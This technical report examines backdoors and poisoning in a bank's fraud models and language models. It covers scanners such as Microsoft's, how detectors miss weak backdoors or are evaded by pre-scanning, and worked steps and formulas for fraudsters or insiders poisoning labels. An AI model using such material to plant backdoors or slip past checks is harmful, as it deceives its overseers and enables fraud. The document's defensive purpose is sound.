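Practical detectors give up on proofs and look for traces that known backdoors leave. Trigger inversion, one of the main approaches, searches for a small change t that pushes many different inputs towards the same answer y*. In its simplest form, it minimises

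average of L(f(x with t), y*) + λ × size(t)

L measures how far the model's answer is from y*, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. For the example bank, the inputs would be frauds that the classifier blocks, and y* would be "legitimate". If one short phrase makes nearly all of them pass, the bank should reject the model.

Inversion suits a fraud classifier better than a chatbot because only one answer is worth testing. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that inversion can work on classifiers with few possible answers but struggles when the answer can be any of more than 32,000 tokens. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest on language models, methods of this kind recovered only about 16% of the triggers, which Khilar reports was comparable to sampling random sentences.

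Neural Cleanse, an early detector for image models, reconstructs a trigger for every class and flags any class whose trigger is abnormally small compared with the others. A fraud model has only two classes, too few for that comparison, so the bank would have to judge what counts as small by running the same search on clean models of its own. It can also limit the search to fields that a fraudster controls, which saves computing time and avoids triggers nobody could use.

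### Results from TrojAI

TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agency IARPA, ran the largest public tests of such detectors. In each round, teams received some clean and some backdoored models to learn from, then submitted detectors that the standards institute NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, give most results as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Among the best results they report are:

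| Models tested | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware classifiers | 135 numbers describing each file | 0.99 |
| Android malware classifiers | Yes-or-no features, such as permissions | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | The first 784 bytes of a session | 0.72 |
| Sentiment classifiers | Text | 0.95 |
| Language models, 2024 round | Text | 1.00 |

The PDF round is the closest to fraud scoring. Its models were small neural networks that used features such as page count to decide whether a file was malicious. The trigger set between 3 and 30 of the most important features to chosen values, and the organisers checked that the altered features could belong to a real file. A fraudster can set features in much the same way by choosing the amount, time and merchant of a payment.

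However, the detectors in that round had a large advantage over a bank because they had learned from other PDF classifiers with known backdoors. The example bank has one fraud classifier and no labelled collection of backdoored ones. For a small tabular network, it could make such a collection by training clean and backdoored versions on its own data, but this would be far more expensive for an 8-billion-parameter language model. Later TrojAI rounds gave the teams fewer models to learn from, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, to imitate this lack of examples. No round covered decision trees or tabular foundation models.

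The perfect score for language models came from a round that only included backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. Weak backdoors don't always make detection this much harder. In an earlier round on question answering, they lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. This matters to a bank because fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it. The bank could end up with a backdoor that is too weak to detect but still lets extra frauds through.

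Clean models also caused false alarms, often because they had learned accidental shortcuts, which the TrojAI teams call natural trojans. Detectors tended to overfit to the round they were built for. The bank can't work out from an AUC of 0.99 how many clean fraud classifiers a detector would reject, or where to set its alarm threshold.

### Inspecting activations

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes on language models with deliberately planted backdoors detected the moment of bad behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting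 prompts that didn't contain the trigger. According to the paper, the result may not carry over to another family of models or to a backdoor trained to avoid the probe.

A probe checks inputs as they arrive, so it doesn't establish before release that a model has no backdoor. It could run on a neural fraud classifier, which has activations like any other network, but at the example bank's payment volume it would raise too many false alarms. Suppose the probe caught all 200 triggered frauds in a month and raised a false alarm on only 0.1% of the 10 million payments. Investigators would receive about 10,200 alarms, 98% of them false.

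*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a finer tool, the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler features. Some features almost perfectly separated prompts containing the trigger from those without it, in language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a backdoor that switched their output to French or German. But a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off might not disable the backdoor.

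Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor does and wants to find out what triggers it. This is closer to the bank's position, since a bank knows that the harmful action is classifying fraud as legitimate. Their activation-based methods recovered triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, in models with toy backdoors, but failed in more realistic settings.

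### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs no examples of the trigger and no idea of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the poisoned examples it was trained on. As Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this under 510 different settings, and a backdoored model often reproduces training examples that include the trigger.
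2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate phrase in front of ordinary prompts and computes a score from three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise have written.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

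A candidate trigger doesn't have to be exact, because many backdoors also respond to part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The main test used 41 language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, all trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence when given a fixed trigger. The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it in the top ten. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. On 12 Llama models it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, a scanner that looks for the attacker's chosen output, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given the target behaviour in advance.

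Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights, works best on backdoors with a fixed answer, applies only to GPT-like language models, and should be one defence among several. Triggers that depend on meaning may leave little for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

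The scanner can't run as it stands on a fraud classifier that returns only a score, because there is no text to leak or compare. It also can't test a tabular model. The bank could use it on the downloaded language model before fine-tuning, or on a language model that extracts fields for a separate scorer. But a clean result for the download doesn't rule out a dormant backdoor that fine-tuning activates. The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues found more generally that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another.

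Other scanners may raise more false alarms than the one that raised none on 13 models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that was first tried on three backdoored and five clean models. It labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them but no associated harmful behaviour. If a bank rejected every model with that label, it might have none left to use.

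### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's own method doesn't run the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are nearly useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning amplifies much the same tokens. The method therefore compares each token's score with that token's average in a few clean fine-tuned models and selects the one that stands out most.

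On two small language models, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, and the method flagged none of six clean models. Khilar then attacked the method by adding its score to the training objective as a penalty. The method failed every time, while the backdoor still worked on every test and the model was just as accurate on ordinary inputs.

The method also needs a trusted base model to subtract. The bank can compare a stranger's fine-tuned version of Llama with Meta's original, but it has nothing to compare with if the publisher trained the base model from scratch. Scanners that look for poisoned LoRA adapters in the weights also avoid running the model, but Khilar cites results in which their AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. None of these methods has been tested on tabular data, where a column value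 has no token to name.

### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean scan depends on three numbers: π, the chance before the scan that the model has a backdoor; d, the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags; and a, the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

This illustration assumes that 1% of the models the bank might download have a backdoor. It sets the detection rate d at 88%, from Microsoft's main test, and the false-alarm rate a at 5%, because a scanner with that rate would still flag none of 13 clean models about half the time. Of 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner misses 12 of them. It also passes 9,405 of the 9,900 clean ones. A model that passes therefore has a 0.13% chance of having a backdoor (12 in 9,417). A model that fails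 has a 15% chance (88 in 583), so an alarm is a reason to investigate or choose another model but does not prove an attack.

The answer changes a good deal with the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.13% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.84% | 3.9% |
| 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |

A bank would probably get a rate below 88%. All 41 models in that test had the same trigger and target sentence, so the figure covers only one backdoor. Nobody has measured the rate for a backdoor that makes a language model leave a risk factor out of a summary, or for one that lowers a fraud score.

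A careful publisher can also run the scanner before uploading and release only a version that passes. The detection rate against that publisher is zero, so a clean scan leaves the bank's 1% estimate almost unchanged. After a clean scan, the bank can reasonably believe only that this version of the model is unlikely to contain a backdoor of the kind the scanner has caught before, planted by someone who didn't prepare for the scanner.

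## Fraudsters who poison the training data with their own payments

Even if the base model has no backdoor, training it on the example bank's own records can teach it to classify payments wrongly. Poisoning means changing what a model learns by adding or altering training data or labels. Fraudsters can do this through their own payments, without access to the bank's database, because the bank never checks the labels on most payments.

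### Where fraud labels come from

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on one that a payment company runs every day. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and record what they learn. Other cardholders dispute payments they didn't make, which can lead to a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment. The company counts any other payment as legitimate if nobody disputes it within a set time, such as a month, and adds it to the training data.

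The example bank labels nearly all of the 9,975,000 payments that pass each month as legitimate because nobody reports them. These include any of the 4,000 missed frauds that go unreported. Reports also take time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real system in which the company blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

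Blocked payments leave a different gap, because a payment that never happened can't produce a chargeback. In his talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat of the payment company Stripe explains that Stripe retrained its model after a year with the same method and amount of data, and the new model was much worse. The old model had been blocking the frauds that the new one needed to learn from.

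Stripe's remedy is to let a small random share of blocked payments through and see which turn out to be fraudulent. If it releases 5%, each released payment stands for 20 and gets a weight of 20 in training. The example bank would release 1,250 of its 25,000 blocked payments a month this way, about 300 of them fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few with the highest scores.

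Insurers face a similar problem with claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that an insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims can misjudge what fraud looks like, and recommends choosing some claims at random. A bank can also estimate the missing outcomes from similar payments. In a test on payment data, *SR-Fraud* (2026) raised recall over a fixed model by 12.3 percentage points with estimated labels and by 15.0 points with true labels. The bank can't use these estimates to confirm whether a particular blocked payment was fraud.

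A fraudster can exploit these weaknesses without altering a stored label. A fraudulent payment can enter the training data as legitimate before anyone reports it, and the false label becomes permanent if the victim rarely reads bank statements or if the fraudster controls the account. Random release also lets a fraudster add false labels among the payments that the bank normally blocks. A released fraud that nobody reports counts as 20 legitimate payments. The fraudster has to send about 20 payments to get one through, so each attempt adds about one false label on average, whereas it would add none if the bank released no blocked payments.

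### Poisoning, evasion, drift and honest error

When a fraudster's €450 transfer from a stolen account scores below 10% and passes, that is evasion, and the fraudster has the money whatever the bank does next. If the bank then trains on the transfer as a legitimate payment, the false label can change how the next model scores similar transfers. A fraudster who makes the transfer partly to cause that change is poisoning the data.

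Drift is a real change in payments. For example, many honest customers might start sending €450 to new payees because a popular new rental service asks for deposits of that size. The new labels are correct and the old model is out of date. An honest label error can occur without an attacker at the labelling stage, such as when a customer overlooks a fraud or an investigator misunderstands what the customer said.

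The hard case is a fraud that goes undetected by luck. The fraudster has never thought about training data, the customer doesn't notice the payment, and the bank records it as legitimate. This is evasion followed by an honest label error, but it affects the next model exactly as deliberate poisoning would, because the training data includes the payment and its label but not the fraudster's motive.

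A series of payments that grows after each retraining suggests deliberate poisoning, but a cautious thief who doesn't know about retraining might also start small. The bank has to correct the same labels either way. Intent matters more to investigators, because a deliberate poisoner will probably come back after the next retraining.

### An experiment with thirty victims

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated deliberate poisoning using transfer data from an Italian bank. They know of no earlier work on poisoning in fraud detection. One data set had about 588,000 transfers from 2012–13, and the other had about 476,000 from 2014–15. The legitimate transfers were real, but the bank had too few confirmed frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones until frauds made up about 1% of each set. Only the later set included any real frauds, at most 627.

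The researchers trained six detectors on the later data: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest, XGBoost, a small neural network, and an active-learning system that combined the random forest with an anomaly detector. In each simulation, an attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers for two months. The attacker could see the customers' past payments and choose the amount and time of each new payment, but couldn't set its label or the features the bank computes from a customer's history.

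Before sending a payment, the attacker tested it on a surrogate, a private model built to imitate the bank's. If the surrogate flagged the payment, the attacker lowered the amount and tried again. The table gives the results when the bank retrained every two weeks. Each range covers results for the six detectors and three attack styles, from cautious to greedy, with each result averaged over three simulations.

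| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker knows about the detector | Total stolen | Customers protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black-box) | Nothing | €41,995–€349,876 | 54–91% |
| Partial (gray-box) | Its features and retraining schedule | €50,892–€388,342 | 53–90% |
| Full (white-box) | Everything | €213,026–€1,029,231 | 0% |

Paladini and colleagues report that when the attacker had limited knowledge, the detector eventually flagged a payment for between 55% and 91% of the 30 customers, after which the bank froze the account. Between 49% and 83% of the attacker's payments still got through. The random forest and the active-learning system limited the losses best. Knowing the features and the schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

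Based on the poisoning rates in the paper, the attacker needed only about 55 to 114 successful frauds in the limited-knowledge attacks, or 0.01% to 0.02% of the data set.

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that real systems process so many payments that even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly inject enough to affect training. To reach the same share of one month's data at the example bank, the attacker would need roughly 1,150 to 2,400 successful frauds, a large operation for a bank that sees 10,000 frauds a month. But an attacker doesn't have to change the whole model, and a few dozen false labels can matter if the bank has seen only a thousand or so similar payments.

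Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. Even the attacker with no knowledge of the detector had 588,000 of the same bank's earlier transfers to train the surrogate on. The attacker must also watch and use a customer's account, which usually requires malware on the customer's device. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out that this is much harder than stealing a card, which limits how many criminals could mount such an attack.

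The assumption most favorable to the attacker is that customers never report a fraud. Spread over all 30 customers, the thefts by an attacker with limited knowledge come to between €1,400 and €12,900 per customer in two months, and many people would notice losses that large.

Other choices made the attack harder. In the initial tests, the detectors flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate payments, while the example bank's classifier flags 0.19%. The attacker also picked victims at random.

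*FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) showed on data from an online shopping platform that fraud detectors protect some customers much worse than others. An attacker who targeted the least protected customers stole 30% more than one who chose customers at random when both used carefully designed payments, and 166% more when both used random payments. The study tested only evasion, but a poisoner could choose victims the same way.

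### One retraining cycle

Here is how one round of the attack might go at the example bank:

1. The fraudster studies the past payments of the stolen accounts, noting the usual amounts and times of day.
2. The fraudster tests a €700 transfer on the surrogate, which flags it, and lowers the amount until the surrogate accepts it at €450. In the experiment, the surrogate rejected about nine out of ten candidate payments.
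3. The fraudster sends 60 such transfers from different accounts. The bank's classifier scores each at 9.5%, just below the threshold, and they all pass.
4. No customer complains for 30 days, so the bank labels all 60 as legitimate.
5. The bank retrains its classifier on data that includes them.
6. The fraudster starts again with larger amounts.

To see what step 5 does, suppose the classifier's score for a transfer is the share of frauds among similar transfers in the training data. Before the attack, the bank had 1,000 similar transfers, of which 95 were frauds.

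| Training data | Frauds by label | Transfers | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 95 | 1,000 | 9.5% | Pass |
| With the 60 as legitimate | 95 | 1,060 | 9.0% | Pass |
| With the 60 as fraud | 155 | 1,060 | 14.6% | Block |

The false labels lower the score by only half a percentage point. Their main effect is to prevent a correction, because retraining on the right labels would have led the bank to start blocking these transfers. If the same dilution affects slightly larger transfers that used to score 10.4%, they now score 9.8% and pass too, so the fraudster can raise the amount.

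The attack also fails if customers report just 11 of the 60 frauds before the bank retrains, because the score then reaches 10% and the bank blocks similar transfers. The Italian results therefore depend heavily on the assumption that victims stay silent. A fraudster can avoid complaints by using accounts they opened or bought, but those accounts hold only the money the fraudster puts in.

A fraud that passes helps the attacker in later rounds, even if the bank never retrains the model. The Italian detectors compared each payment with the customer's history, for example by checking whether the payee was new and how much the customer had sent to that payee in the past 30 days. The fraudulent payment becomes part of that history, so the next transfer to the same payee looks more normal.

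Paladini and colleagues didn't test a detector that was never retrained, so their results don't show how much of the stolen money was due to poisoned training. Some of it may have been stolen because the attackers were programmed to increase their amounts. The frequency of retraining usually made little difference, which suggests that poisoning may not have been the main cause, but even the slower schedule allowed several rounds of retraining in two months. Against an attacker with full knowledge, however, the neural network lost between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining, almost double its losses with retraining every two weeks.

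### Why outlier filters miss these payments

A common defence against poisoning is to remove unusual examples before training. This works if the poison lies far from the other data, as random or crudely altered examples often do. In this attack, the fraudster matches each payment to the customer's usual amounts and times, so it falls among that customer's legitimate payments. A filter strict enough to remove the poison would also remove many legitimate payments that are slightly unusual.

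Paladini and colleagues tried two such filters and found no consistent benefit. When the attacker had limited knowledge, average thefts ranged from 32% lower to 46% higher, depending on the detector and the filter. The researchers attributed this variation to which victims the attacker happened to pick. A standard form of adversarial training, which trains a neural network on slightly altered inputs, didn't help much either.

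Models outside fraud detection can be poisoned too. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) presents an attack on models that predict numbers. The attacker chooses malicious training data that does as much damage as possible while staying hard to detect, and the attack gets past existing defences.

These filters check payments one at a time, so they could miss a pattern across accounts. A real thief has to collect the money somewhere, and 60 transfers that look normal separately might all go to the same few payees. The Italian experiment couldn't test this because the attacker's payments went to randomly chosen account numbers.

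### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues had more success with a defence that prepares the detector for the attacker's first payment. Each time the bank retrains, it does the following:

1. It trains the detector as usual.
2. It picks random legitimate payments and changes the details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the payee, the internet address and the session. It leaves the amount and time as they were.
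3. It runs the altered payments through the detector and keeps those that pass.
4. It puts them in the training data in place of the originals, with the label "fraud", and trains the detector again.

The number of artificial frauds depended on the detector. XGBoost got the smallest share, 10%, and the SVM the largest, 50%.

With the defence in place, thefts by attackers with limited knowledge fell by between 12.84% and 100% in 35 of the 36 combinations of detector, attack style and attacker knowledge. In the other, a black-box test of the active-learning system, thefts rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491. The paper's introduction gives the range as a reduction of 31.89% to 95.55%, which the results table doesn't support. XGBoost did best in these tests, with losses of at most €3,270. Against an attacker who knew everything, including the defence, thefts fell by 18% to 84%, but the detectors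 still didn't protect a single customer.

The defence mostly stops the first payment. If an attacker gets that payment through, the detector still has trouble spotting the later ones. The defence also assumes that the bank starts with clean training data and knows roughly how the attacker works. The same researchers designed both the attack and the artificial frauds, and they left for future work any test against attackers who adapt to the defence.

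False positives rose by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the detector. At the example bank, that would mean blocking between 21,500 and 34,700 legitimate payments a month instead of 19,000. If recall stayed at 60%, precision would fall from 24% to between 15% and 22%. A bank that faces no poisoners would block these extra payments without any benefit.

### What changes with a pretrained model

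None of the six detectors was pretrained, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a pretrained payment model. The basic weakness should carry over, because fine-tuning relies on the same labels. The neural network is the closest of the six to such a model, and the defence worked less well for it than for XGBoost. The defence reduced thefts by 45% to 92% when attackers had limited knowledge, and the neural network's false positives grew fastest as the researchers added artificial frauds.

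Pretraining can also make each label matter more. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a payment model at Ant International on unlabelled histories and fine-tuned it for a digital wallet business. With only 76 labelled frauds, the model caught 27.75% of the risky payments when it flagged the riskiest 0.5%. The same network without pretraining caught 10.41%, even with all 732 labelled frauds. This is very useful to a new business, but when a bank has only 76 known frauds, it is a serious loss if another dozen go unreported.

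The model takes up to 300 of a customer's past payments as input, so a fraudster can influence the score through the account's history as well as through training. Han and colleagues describe account warming, in which a fraudster builds up routine-looking activity before misusing the account. The early payments may be genuine, in which case even perfect labelling would mark them as legitimate.

How long the poison lasts depends on how the bank updates its pretrained model. If the bank trains a new adapter from the same base model each month, correcting a label or deleting a payment removes its influence from the next adapter. If the bank continues training from last month's weights, some of the influence may remain after the correction. With a tabular foundation model, a false label affects the scores without any retraining, from the moment its row enters the context until the bank removes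 it.

### False fraud reports

An attacker can also push the model in the other direction by making genuine payments and reporting them as fraud. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, mentions both directions. Lunghi and colleagues describe attacks that cause false positives in order to deny people a service, which for a bank means blocking honest customers.

Suppose that the example bank's training data contains 1,000 payments to a small online shop, 20 of them frauds, and that the score again equals the share of frauds. To raise it from 2% to 10%, the attacker needs 89 more payments with false reports:

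(20 + 89) / (1,000 + 89) = 10.0%

After the next retraining, the bank would block payments to the shop. A competitor or an extortionist might want this, and refunds on the disputed payments could cover much of the cost.

Getting legitimate payments labelled as fraud is in one respect easier than getting frauds labelled as legitimate, because the attacker makes the report and doesn't have to rely on others not reporting. Fraud labels are also rare, so each one has more influence. Han and colleagues give the two classes equal total weight in training, so in their wallet data one fraud label counts as much as about 40 legitimate ones.

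However, the bank can question the account holder behind every false report, and 89 disputes against one small shop would stand out. An investigator could check whether the goods arrived, or whether the payment came from the customer's usual device. Paladini and colleagues didn't test this attack, so there are no comparable figures for the damage it could do.

### Fast retraining or mature labels

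A bank that retrains quickly learns about new kinds of fraud sooner, but it also trains on payments that customers haven't had time to dispute. Using Ant International's figures for April and May 2026, Han and colleagues measured the delay for each fraud report that had arrived by late October. The last column applies those delays to the example bank's 4,000 missed frauds a month, assuming that customers eventually report them all.

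| Wait before training | Reports received | Missed frauds still labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 65.5% | 1,380 |
| 60 days | 85.7% | 570 |
| 90 days | 93.9% | 240 |
| 120 days | 98.3% | 70 |

Frauds that nobody ever reports would add the same number to every row, so waiting doesn't protect the bank from a fraudster who uses accounts with no one to complain. In Manapat's example, Stripe waited 60 days. By Ant's figures, waiting another 30 days would correct about 330 more labels at the example bank, but the model would learn each new fraud method a month later.

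The bank could estimate how many fraud reports are still to come. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates fail if customers start reporting faster or slower, and that the earliest reports may not be typical. A fraudster who picks customers who rarely check their accounts causes both problems.

In *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026), every method of correcting for loan outcomes that weren't yet known still gave figures that were too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 during a crisis.

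Shorter delays don't always help, even without an attacker. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested automatic retraining on several data streams unrelated to fraud. Getting labels sooner improved results on some streams and made them worse on another. A bank therefore has to test its schedule on its own past data, using only the labels it had at the time.

A fraud detection system can use different delays for different labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues retrain daily, training one classifier on investigators' recent decisions and another on older payments whose waiting period has ended, then combine the two scores. A fraudster can't get a false label into the first classifier's training data just by staying unnoticed, because those labels come from investigators who contacted the cardholder. The two classifiers need to be separate because investigators mostly see suspicious payments,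 which are a poor sample of all payments.

The example bank could do the same by waiting 60 to 90 days before it labels a payment legitimate because nobody has reported it. It could use customers' fraud reports sooner, but only after a basic check, because using them unchecked would make false reports more effective. It should also store the source and date of each label. When a late report arrives, the bank can then correct the label, find similar payments that it labeled legitimate only because nobody had reported them, and train a new adapter from the original base model.

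## False labels and planted triggers in the fine-tuning data

A fraudster who poisons the example bank's data with their own payments has to get each one past the classifier and hope that no customer complains. Someone who can write to the data avoids both problems, because they can add a payment that never happened or change the label on a real one, and the bank will train on it.

### Who can write to the data

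At the example bank, the people with this access include fraud investigators, the engineers who run the data pipeline and any contractor who labels customer messages or dispute notes. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, most of whom work at the German insurer Debeka, add brokers and local branches to the list in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024). They argue that altering a single branch's records could be enough, because some attacks need very few rows.

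Outsiders can also poison a bank's training data. A vendor can do so through the labelled fraud cases it sells to the bank, and anyone can do so by publishing a data set of scam messages. Banks also pool what they know about fraud, sometimes through federated learning, in which each member trains on its own records and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server. *When AI Meets Wall Street* points out that privacy rules prevent the server from inspecting the data behind those changes, so a dishonest member can send poisoned changes.

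### Label flipping and planted triggers

Label flipping changes the label on a training row and leaves the other fields unchanged. To plant a trigger, the attacker also puts a chosen pattern into some rows, so the model learns to connect the pattern with a label. The result is a backdoor like those in pretrained weights, except that the bank's own training creates it.

In a dirty-label attack, the rows containing the trigger have the wrong label. For example, the attacker adds the trigger to some fraudulent payments and marks them legitimate. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to legitimate payments, so an investigator who rechecks every label finds no errors.

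An attacker can poison the data to change the decision on particular payments (targeted poisoning) or to make the model worse in general (indiscriminate poisoning).

### Hiding 250 rows among ten million

Suppose a pattern occurs in 50 of the month's payments, 20 of them fraudulent. As in the previous section, assume the classifier's score is the share of frauds among matching training rows. The score is then 40%, and the bank blocks these payments.

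An attacker now adds 250 matching rows labelled legitimate. The score falls to 20 in 300, or 6.7%, and every fraud with the pattern passes. The added rows make up 0.0025% of the month's data.

In general, if n training rows match the pattern, f of them are frauds and the threshold is t, the attacker needs to add more than

m = f/t − n

rows. Here that is 20/0.1 − 50 = 150. An insider who can edit existing labels needs far fewer changes: marking 16 of the 20 frauds as legitimate leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

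Because legitimate payments far outnumber frauds, a bank may discard most of the legitimate ones before training. Suppose the example bank keeps every fraud but only 1 in 100 legitimate rows. About 2.5 of the 250 poison rows survive. This is a limited defence because the bank also discards 99% of the genuine legitimate rows, which makes all its scores too high, so it has to rescale the threshold. For example, a payment with a 10% probability of fraud has odds of 1 to 9. After the sampling, its odds are 100 to 9, or a probability of 91.7%.

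| Training data | Matching frauds | Matching legitimate rows | Score | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows, clean | 20 | 30 | 40% | 10% | Block |
| All rows, poisoned | 20 | 280 | 6.7% | 10% | Pass |
| 1 in 100, clean | 20 | 0.3 on average | 98.5% | 91.7% | Block |
| 1 in 100, poisoned | 20 | 2.8 on average | 87.7% | 91.7% | Pass |

The expected effect is the same, but the result now depends on chance. The attack works if at least two matching legitimate rows remain after sampling, which happens about 77% of the time with 250 poison rows and 97% with 500.

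A real classifier learns from similar payments as well as exact matches, so the attacker could need more or fewer rows than this.

### The claim that 5% of flipped labels nearly halves recall

*When AI Meets Wall Street* reports that flipping 5% of the labels in an insurance-fraud data set cut a classifier's recall from 88% to 47%. In the original study, *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on data from a set of 1,000,000 claims, once with the original labels and once with some flipped at random. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5% and precision from 79% to 38%, while the share of legitimate claims wrongly flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%.

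These figures don't fit together. If φ is the share of frauds in the test data, then

accuracy = φ × recall + (1 − φ) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Solving for φ gives 20% before the attack and 45% after it, so the two sets of results can't come from the same test data. The reported precision implies different shares, about 2% and 3.5%. The paper also describes the attack inconsistently, in one place as flipping 5% of the fraud labels and in another as flipping 5% of both kinds of label.

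Random flips would probably affect the example bank quite differently. If an attacker marked a random 5% of frauds as legitimate, a payment that used to score p would score about 0.95p, so only payments that used to score between 10% and 10.5% would start to pass. Also marking 5% of legitimate payments as frauds would add about 499,500 false frauds and change a score of p to 0.05 + 0.9p. The bank would then block everything that used to score above 5.6%, which would raise recall but also block many more honest customers' payments. A real model might memorise some of the false labels and do worse, but the 88% to 47% result is too inconsistent to use as an estimate.

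*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested random label flipping on network-intrusion data and also found it weak. At a flip rate of 10%, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL stayed above 99% accuracy. At 20%, TabICL fell to 88% and TabPFN-2.5 to 99%.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes a 2022 experiment on financial forecasting in which the attacker ranked the training examples by profitability and swapped the buy and sell labels on the worst 10%. Trading losses rose by more than 130%.

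### Backdoor experiments on tables

*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* planted triggers in four public data sets, one of them about loans, and in a synthetic one. It mainly targeted three transformers, neural networks that learn how the fields of a row relate to each other. In the simplest attack, the researchers set one field to a value outside its normal range and gave the row the label they wanted. When 3% of the training rows contained the trigger, the attack worked nearly every time in all but one case, even with the trigger in the least suitable field. At lower rates, the choice of field mattered a lot, and a poor choice could require at least 20 times as many poisoned rows.

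A simple range check would catch an impossible value, so the researchers also built triggers from three ordinary values that never occurred together in the clean data. Poisoning 0.4% of rows or less with the most effective values gave a success rate near 100% in almost every case, while the least conspicuous values required up to 3% in most cases. A clean-label attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most experiments. The attacks also worked on XGBoost, so a bank can't avoid the problem by going back to decision trees.

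*CatBack* creates triggers that combine categories, such as merchant type, with numbers. It converts each category to a number based on how common it is, computes a single set of changes that pushes many rows towards the target label, and converts the category numbers back to categories. On five data sets and four kinds of model, including XGBoost, the attack succeeded about 100% of the time in most cases. It also worked on models trained through Google's Vertex AI service. The attacker in these tests has access to the whole training set, as an engineer or data vendor might.

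Results on insurance data are more mixed. Kühlem and colleagues trained decision trees and a neural network on 15,420 vehicle-insurance claims, 923 of them fraudulent, and separately on a set of health-insurance records. The backdoors worked well on the models for one data set and poorly on those for the other.

The fraud detectors in that study were also crude. The decision-tree model caught 95.7% of frauds but flagged 44% of legitimate claims. A model that flags so many claims may respond to a trigger differently from one that blocks 0.25% of payments.

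Kühlem and colleagues explain that such attacks can fail in practice because the attacker can't freely change facts that the insurer verifies, such as a customer's age. The insurer may also drop or combine fields before training, which can destroy the pattern.

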